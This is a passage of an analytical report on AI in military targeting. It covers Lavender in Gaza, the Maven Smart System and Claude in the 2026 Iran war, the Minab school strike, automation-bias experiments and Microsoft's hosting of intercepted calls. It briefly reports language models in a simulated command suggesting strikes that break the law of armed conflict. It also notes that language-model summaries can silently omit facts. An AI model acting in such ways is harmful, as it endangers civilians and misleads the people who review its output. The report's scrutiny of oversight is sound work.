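Officers also relied on a crude model to estimate how many civilians were near a target. According to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023, in a largely deserted part of Gaza City, a strike that the military said was aimed at a tunnel hit a house where 52 members of one extended family were sheltering. Surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead, while the model would have estimated that only a handful of civilians remained. American special-operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, used faulty data and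 inexact approximations.

### What commanders decided and what the software changed

Commanders, not Lavender, decided how many civilians a strike could kill. The order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths per strike came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely rose to ten or more. Commanders also decided to treat every member of the armed wing as a target regardless of rank, to bomb men at home, and to save guided bombs for more important people.

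A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much these decisions mattered. Suppose the air force strikes 100 homes from a list that is 90% correct, and each strike kills 15 bystanders, the lower of the two limits the officers reported. The strikes kill 1,500 bystanders and ten men wrongly taken for fighters. A perfect list would spare those ten men and the 150 people around them, about a tenth of the dead. Keeping the flawed list but cutting the limit to five would spare 1,000 people, and probably more, because B. said that a limit of five made it "really difficult for us to attack" when a whole family was at home.

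The later course of the war also suggests that orders mattered a great deal. On 5 November 2023 the leadership began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to troops. By late January, officers needed special permission for nearly all deadly strikes except those on the most senior commanders. The number of munitions used fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May, although the military still had the software. The new rules cannot explain the whole decline, because bombs were also running short, the United States was pressing for restraint, and most of the homes that the tracking programs relied on were damaged or empty.

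The software increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. In 2014 the army struck at most 6,231 targets in 51 days. In 2023 it struck 15,000 in 35 days, about three and a half times the daily rate. The air force used up much of its vetted target bank within days, so with the old methods the army would soon have run short of people and buildings to strike, even under a permissive order.

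The software also made it easy to expand the list. One officer told +972 Magazine that he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Under the old procedure, staff would have had to build a case against each person, and someone might have objected.

The Israeli government might have bombed as heavily without these systems. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), summarising a +972 investigation, recounts a cabinet exchange 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings flattened.

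Even so, the army went on classifying what it bombed as targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI let it do this quickly and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This is a serious objection to separating policy from software too neatly, because a commander who must attack only approved targets can use a permissive limit on a large scale only if something keeps producing targets. It also means a more accurate Lavender would not have solved the problem and might have made the bombing easier to defend.

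### An internal rule and those who could enforce it

As a safeguard, the Israeli military relies on its own directive that an analyst must verify each target. It can change such rules quickly and on its own. On 8 October 2023 the high command limited the number of civilians that all strikes combined could endanger to 500 a day, and two days later it removed the limit.

Officers and military lawyers could object to a strike or stop it, but punishment was rare. By December 2024 the army was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, after a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and prosecutors had charged nobody. A panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of other strikes.

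Outsiders learned how the reviews worked mainly because participants talked to reporters. In Israel it is a crime to describe military technology without the government's approval.

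## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States has described its targeting software far more openly than Israel has. Pentagon officials have demonstrated the Maven Smart System in public, and the admiral in charge of the 2026 war with Iran praised AI tools on video. They have said much more about the system's speed than about how people review its proposals. On the first day of that war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit a girls' school that an American intelligence agency had labelled a military target.

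### From a yellow box to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and it was first used to search the footage with computer vision. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The project grew into a platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which implies about 80,000 by May 2026.

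A target can start as a detection in a drone or satellite image. Vision models draw a yellow box around anything that resembles the objects they were trained to recognise, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Maven then shows the detection on a map together with radar data, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024, Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising The Economist, if an Iranian writes on Telegram that a missile launcher has just passed the house, Maven can match the message with satellite data on emissions from military radios and generate a target.

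To nominate a target, the user moves the detection into a targeting workflow. Truthdig's hostile opinion piece *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, does this with "left click, right click, left click". An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could carry out the strike, and the user can compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result. Stanley said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

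Approval involves more people than the demonstration suggests. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes earlier stages, in which a commander uses a database of targets to prepare options for particular scenarios. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains a list of fixed sites that goes back decades and is scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Defense One (2026) notes that department policy still requires humans to select every target.

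However, the software can make the last step very short. Palantir staff told Rozouvan in May 2026 that parts of the platform can run automatically once a person approves a target, connecting the sensor to the weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

### What the language models do

A vision model labels and locates objects in an image, while a large language model works with text, so an analyst can question it in plain English. CSIS describes tools in Maven that answer questions about uploaded documents and others that let staff build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery, said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses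 of action. Language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. During the war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, although Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the department over the company's use restrictions. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

Language models also make errors that are harder for a reviewer to see. An analyst can catch a vision model labelling a bus as a missile launcher by looking at the picture. But if a language model summarises forty reports and omits the one that mentions a clinic, the summary still looks complete. To find the omission, the analyst would have to do the reading that the summary was meant to save.

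### What the published figures measure

The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For the war itself, DefenseScoop reports a running total from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a later count by the White House.

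| Figure | Date | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 staff instead of more than 2,000 | 2023–24 | Staff needed to match the 2003 cell in exercises | CSIS |
| Tenfold gain from computer vision, a further fivefold from language models | 2026 | One anonymous official's estimate of targeting speed | CSIS |
| More than 1,000 targets | First 24 hours of the war | Targets struck with Maven's help | CSIS |
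| More than 5,500 targets | 11 March 2026 | Targets struck in 12 days | DefenseScoop |
| More than 13,000 targets | 8 April 2026 | Targets struck in 38 days | Klare |

The war figures count the targets American forces hit, which Maven did not necessarily find. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before the system existed. American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, fewer than the roughly 430 a day that Israel struck in Gaza in late 2023, though the two militaries may count targets differently.

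None of these figures measures accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since then. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but the evidence it gives is about speed and staffing.

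### What officials confirmed about the war

In a video on 11 March, Cooper said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his forces sift through data, and that work that used to take hours or days could now take seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he told a later Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop". If he is right, a person approved every strike. He did not say in either statement how long the approvals took or what evidence people looked at.

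Accounts of Claude's role conflict. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News (*Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*) that the model did not draw up target lists.

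The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats the stronger claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. About that many targets were struck that day, so someone may have confused the two figures. There may also be little practical difference between a point of interest and a suggested target if officers nominate most of what the software highlights.

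### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on the same block as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show a fence between the two by 2016. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. Three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession on the morning of 28 February, while at least 170 pupils were there, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Iranian officials' counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, most of them children.

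By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had passed on data that labelled the building as a military target. Central Command officers used this data to create the strike coordinates. Officers are expected to check old DIA data against NGA imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

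The Los Angeles Times later found that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site looked different, according to The Decoder's summary of its report. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

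The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had demanded the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. By mid-September the Pentagon had published nothing.

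The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, published its conclusions on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had hit the school and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the experts found no evidence of military use of the school. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they concluded the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base.

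This does not mean that the attackers knew they were hitting a school. The mission found that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). It found that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" but did not update its databases or confirm that the building was a military objective. President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose is compatible with this finding. The Galić judgment accepted recklessness, but the International Criminal Court generally requires more. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding.

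If a database label was enough to override the American manual's presumption of civilian status, the presumption did not protect the school. The mission expected the attacker to check the label.

### What is known about AI's part

The public evidence suggests that AI did not pick the school. The military label came from the DIA, and Albergotti's sources say planners had probably put the compound on the target list long before the war. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The newspaper's account does not support Klare's claim that the school was on an "AI-generated target list".

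The question remains open because the March findings were preliminary and the full inquiry is unpublished. The accounts by The New York Times and Albergotti do not establish whether Maven ranked the site, matched it with the missiles or summarised any document about it. They also do not establish whether anyone asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, which reviewers can request when a target looks odd.

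Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven processing targets faster than people can validate them. That is plausible for targets found during the fighting, but it is a weaker explanation for a fixed building that had been separate from the base for about ten years, since staff could have checked it in any of those years. American forces also made grave errors before language models were used in targeting. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike in the same country that killed ten civilians.

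Speed may have mattered in a less direct way. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, so its records on naval sites may have been poorer than those on missiles. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day gets further down its list than one that can strike 100, and is more likely to reach entries that nobody has examined recently. But Trump had made the Iranian navy a priority in this war, so a slower campaign might have hit the same block.

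### How an old record passes a human check

An officer can review a target carefully and still misidentify it if everything in the folder comes from the same outdated database entry. Suppose a list contains 1,000 buildings, and 20 of them have become civilian since the database last recorded their use. A reviewer who checks each nomination against the database will find that all 1,000 match, as will a second reviewer and a lawyer who use the same database. None of the three will catch the 20 errors. One person with recent images that reveal the change in four cases out of five would catch 16.

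More time with the same folder would not help, and more signatures would not help either if each person assumes that somebody else has verified the source. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people.

At Minab, the label may have been a bigger problem than the age of the imagery. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, around the time the analyst noticed the change and at least three years after the fence went up, so it would have shown the fence. A reviewer who already believes a building belongs to a naval base may see the fence and not question that belief. Albergotti's sources similarly say that reviewers had little reason to doubt the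 label without an older picture for comparison.

The optional vetting by intelligence agencies is meant to catch such errors. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command asked for the vetting. An easier safeguard would be to display the date of the newest evidence beside every target, so that a ten-year-old label does not look as reliable as a detection from ten minutes ago.

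### Better checks or more strikes

Software could probably have caught this error. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss it. Each night, a program could compare every site on a target list with public maps and recent images and send any conflicts to a person. No staff could do that by hand for thousands of sites. The analyst's 2019 note also supports connecting systems, because it went unread in a tool that nobody had linked to the database. A single platform can also keep one record of a target from detection to strike, which is difficult when analysts carry printouts between terminals.

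These are mostly arguments for what the department could build. By 2026 Central Command had connected well over 179 sources to Maven, and the note still did not reach the commanders.

The best argument that speed need not ruin the review comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director. He said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3%, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour day, analysing it. If Maven did all the gathering, the same staff could analyse ten times as many targets, spend as long on each as before, and still have more than half the day free. However, 14 minutes a day was already little time for analysis, and gathering data by hand may have made analysts more likely to notice how old each document was.

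Commanders decide whether anyone uses the freed time for checking. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review", but he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

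The department has recently favoured speed. Its 2022 plan on civilian harm had added civilian mapping, more detailed planning and investigations after strikes. Critics said that planners already applied the law of war and that the extra steps hampered operations. Newswav reports that Trump officials scrapped the plan. Civilian mapping is meant to find sites like the school in Minab, though nobody can say whether it would have found this one.

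### Evidence for an audit of human review

Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions would be true whether they reviewed targets carefully or approved them automatically. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the review time for each target as well as the average, because an average can hide hasty reviews of the hardest cases. The number of targets each reviewer handled per shift also matters. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves over eight hours, they would have less than ten minutes per target on average.

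Rejection rates are harder to interpret, because a unit that rejects 3% of nominations may have excellent nominations or inattentive reviewers. An auditor could find out which by planting known errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations were civilian buildings that the auditor had added, and reviewers rejected 30 nominations in total. If those 30 included 18 of the planted buildings, that would suggest careful review, while including only two would suggest that reviewers were missing errors.

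The logs would have to record what the reviewer opened, the date of each source, what the software displayed or summarised, and which version of the model produced it. They should also record any request for vetting or an image comparison. An auditor could use such a log to answer most of the open questions about AI in the Minab case. To count how many approved targets turned out to be civilian, the auditor would also need assessments made after the strikes. Senator Kelly's bill would require records that cover much of the decision-making part of this list.

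The department now controls nearly all of this evidence. The requirement that humans select every target is its own policy, and the people best placed to notice a breach work for Central Command or the intelligence agencies. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the strikes, and lawmakers were still asking for the Minab findings in July. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to publish the findings and discipline or prosecute those responsible. Inspectors with security clearance could audit the logs without publishing every target folder. They could release only the review times, rejection rates and error rates, which would reveal little about intelligence sources.

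## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Outsiders cannot measure how carefully officers reviewed targets in Gaza or Iran, because the armies keep the logs private. In an experiment, the researcher decides which recommendations are wrong and can count how often people accept them.

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Most of the experiments on the use of force concern errors of commission. Some also test for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

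### Random advice on whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight greyscale pictures for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

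In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample changed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people did the task online and changed theirs in 67% of such cases. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that only displayed its answer in a text box still changed people's minds 65% of the time.

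When the robot disagreed with them, participants' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Accuracy in the second experiment could fall below the 50% expected from guessing because a robot that randomly contradicts people who are right 65% of the time is wrong in 65% of those disagreements.

Participants could look at the returned picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so extra time gave them nothing to check. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less confident at the start, averaging about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. Deferring to a second opinion about a faint memory is not foolish unless one knows that the opinion is worthless, and participants never learned how accurate they or the robot had been. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures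 and call for tests on soldiers and police.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 12 short video clips to each of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees, who could see the evidence for themselves, played a gunner protecting colleagues and clicked a mouse to shoot. Some clips had correct labels like those from object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

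Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and suggest that this warning may have led them to ignore the labels. But Holbrook's participants heard a similar warning and followed the robot anyway. A better explanation seems to be that the rifle or camera was visible in the Australian clips, so the trainees did not have to rely on the labels. A modest effect could also have gone undetected in a sample of 81. Ignoring the labels was not necessarily good judgment. In one set of clips, the trainees made many more wrong decisions when the approaching person held a camera than a rifle, and correct labels did not significantly help.

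### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

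How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. These rates include sensible changes as well as mistaken ones, so they are not error rates.

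Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who had attended university and were at most 25 years old. This time they counted how often people followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer, using only the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice.

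The cadets did this in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did it in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but they accept that their design cannot prove it. Nobody assigned the training at random, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets did. Greater knowledge of AI, at least as the survey measured it, doesn't seem to explain the gap, which persisted after the adjustment for AI background.

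Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure apparently includes rounds in which someone already had the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed, so it is not clear evidence of strong algorithm aversion. If it counted only real rejections, people would have turned down nearly all the correct advice, because only about half the advice was correct.

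### Soldiers with a copy of a real targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports the experiments closest to actual targeting. They rebuilt the interface of a decision aid that a military has used for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

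Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He found no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. It is weaker evidence about how many bad strikes they would stop, because it compares trust in software with trust in analysts. Someone who approves 80% of the analysts' nominations and 70% of the software's is averse to algorithms by this measure, but may still approve most of the mistaken nominations from both.

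This experimental evidence also does not refute the officers who described approvals in Gaza that took about 20 seconds. Participants in an experiment are free to reject a recommendation, whereas those officers said they had to treat the list much like an order. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation. A test of individual bias would not detect that fault.

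Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five trade-offs between soldiers' and civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and the human had almost the same influence (49% and 48%). When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

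The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes are not errors. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds on their own. But the law leaves a similar judgment to commanders when they assess proportionality, and the study suggests that the last recommendation they see on the screen could affect their decision.

There is less evidence on language models as advisers. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of generative AI on military thinking and decisions "unexplored". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that language models in a simulated command suggested strikes that break the law of armed conflict, but no people reviewed the suggestions.

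*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. The comparison with medicine is rough, but if the same holds for intelligence officers, professional training alone will not protect them from this bias.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

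In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had the authority to stop the system. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in a decision aid started a chain of human and machine failures, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings made those failures worse.

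Authority to intervene helps only if the operator has some reason to use it. If the display shows an aircraft as a missile and no other source contradicts it, the operator has little reason to object.

Teaching crews to distrust their machines would be unsafe. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

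### Which remedies researchers have tested

Much of the advice on improving human review goes beyond what these experiments measured.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public | That training caused the difference |
| Displayed uncertainty | Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser was well tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing | The effect of showing uncertainty beside each recommendation |
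| Forced delay or deliberation | Prompts to think analytically reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task cited by Holbrook and colleagues | Any effect on decisions about force |
| More evidence | Detailed information removed Israeli personnel's preference for human sources | That they caught more errors |
| The person's judgment first | Holbrook's participants answered first and still gave way in 58% to 67% of disagreements | Whether they would have given way more often otherwise |
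| A second reviewer | None of these experiments compared one reviewer with two | Any effect |

The cadets' response to the reliability label is less reassuring than it sounds, because the label had no connection with accuracy in the experiment, so a "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as any other. In service, such a label would help only if it reflected the system's performance where the army was using it. The matched young members of the public barely responded to the label.

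More information about why the software flagged someone does not give the reviewer independent evidence. A review of research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs push users to verify outputs independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Asking reviewers for their judgment before showing them the machine's recommendation may not prevent deference, but it leaves a record of when the recommendation changed their minds. An auditor can then look at those cases.

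A second reviewer is likely to help more when the two reviewers' errors are independent. If each independently misses 60% of errors in the machine's recommendations, 36% will get past both. If they look at the same screen and tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could stay close to 60%.

### Students, online volunteers and trained staff

Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the general public, arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to perform an aircraft identification task differently. Their later study with Samotin weakens that argument, because cadets made about half as many errors of commission as civilians of similar age and education. The cadets were also right in 77% of the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians. Online samples may therefore exaggerate how readily trained staff follow bad advice when they can check it.

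Short experiments probably also make people look more careful than they would be at work. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a targeting officer may review nominations all night. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can lose the ability to do it themselves, which an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot measure.

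The experimental advisers were also wrong far more often than an army would expect of a working system. In the aircraft and drone tasks, about half the advice was wrong or random. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 good nominations in a row may therefore be less alert to the next one than the participants in these studies were.

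Cadets are not serving officers either, and they have not worked under a superior who wants more targets. The Israeli study comes closer to the right population, but the best evidence would come from testing staff during their normal work.

### Could a standard of review be measurable?

Doctrine could set a minimum review time, which is easy to log. It would rule out the worst practices, but a reviewer can meet it by waiting without examining the recommendation. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time with the picture and still followed random advice.

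In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish set out six dimensions of human control from NATO research. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. All six are matters of degree. Boardman and McNeish recommend ways to support them but do not set a minimum standard.

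An auditor could measure the combined effect of several of these by planting known errors in the normal queue. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The auditor would also need to plant nominations known to be sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

The test needs a fairly large sample of planted errors. If reviewers must catch 18 out of 20 to pass, one who normally catches 90% of errors would pass only about 68% of the time, while one who normally catches 70% would pass about 4% of the time. If they must catch 85 out of 100, the better reviewer would pass 96% of the time and the worse one almost never.

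The planted cases should resemble real mistakes, such as a phone that a suspect has given to his brother or a database entry that predates the school now on the site. If every reviewer misses the school, the target folder lacks the necessary evidence, and replacing the reviewers would not help. If a reviewer approves a planted target, the software must remove it before anyone assigns a weapon to it. For very fast operations, running the test in exercises would be safer, although reviewers may behave better there than in real operations.

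A ministry could set a minimum rejection rate for planted errors and a minimum approval rate for sound nominations in its doctrine, and require that a unit's use of the system be suspended if the unit fails to meet either one. The experiments don't show what these rates should be, so the ministry would have to choose them based on how much harm an error would do and how many errors the system normally makes.

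A contract could require the supplier to build the planting and logging functions, and could make continued use of the model depend on the reviewers' scores. The supplier could enforce that condition only if the ministry let it, or an independent auditor, see the scores. The ministry might refuse, because an adversary, a court or a newspaper that obtained the scores would learn how often the army's reviewers fail.

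## Cloud suppliers' terms and the Israeli military

Israel built Lavender and the Gospel itself, but its military also rents storage and computing power from American cloud companies, whose terms forbid certain uses. In September 2025 Microsoft cited its terms when it switched off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Google and Amazon signed a contract in 2021 that forbids them to do the same, according to leaked documents.

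### The store of intercepted calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the version published by the partner +972 Magazine, draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit set up a separate area of Azure. Israeli sources said the unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

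By July 2025 the Israeli military stored about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. According to an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek, the military cross-checks such intelligence with its own AI targeting systems. If so, Microsoft was hosting intelligence used to nominate targets, several steps removed from the officer who approved a strike.

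Microsoft said it had thought the work was about cybersecurity and had not known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source doubted this, at least for managers at the Israeli subsidiary, who had heard that the unit was running out of server space for audio files. Both accounts may be true, since local staff can guess things without executives at headquarters hearing about them.

### Why the first review found nothing

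In May 2025, after an investigation in which it interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on clouds run by other companies.

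Neither limit explains why the review missed the calls, because the calls were on Microsoft's own cloud. A better explanation is that Microsoft does not open customers' content in such investigations, as its president, Brad Smith, told employees in September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The second review, which Microsoft gave to the law firm Covington & Burling, followed the same rule and relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

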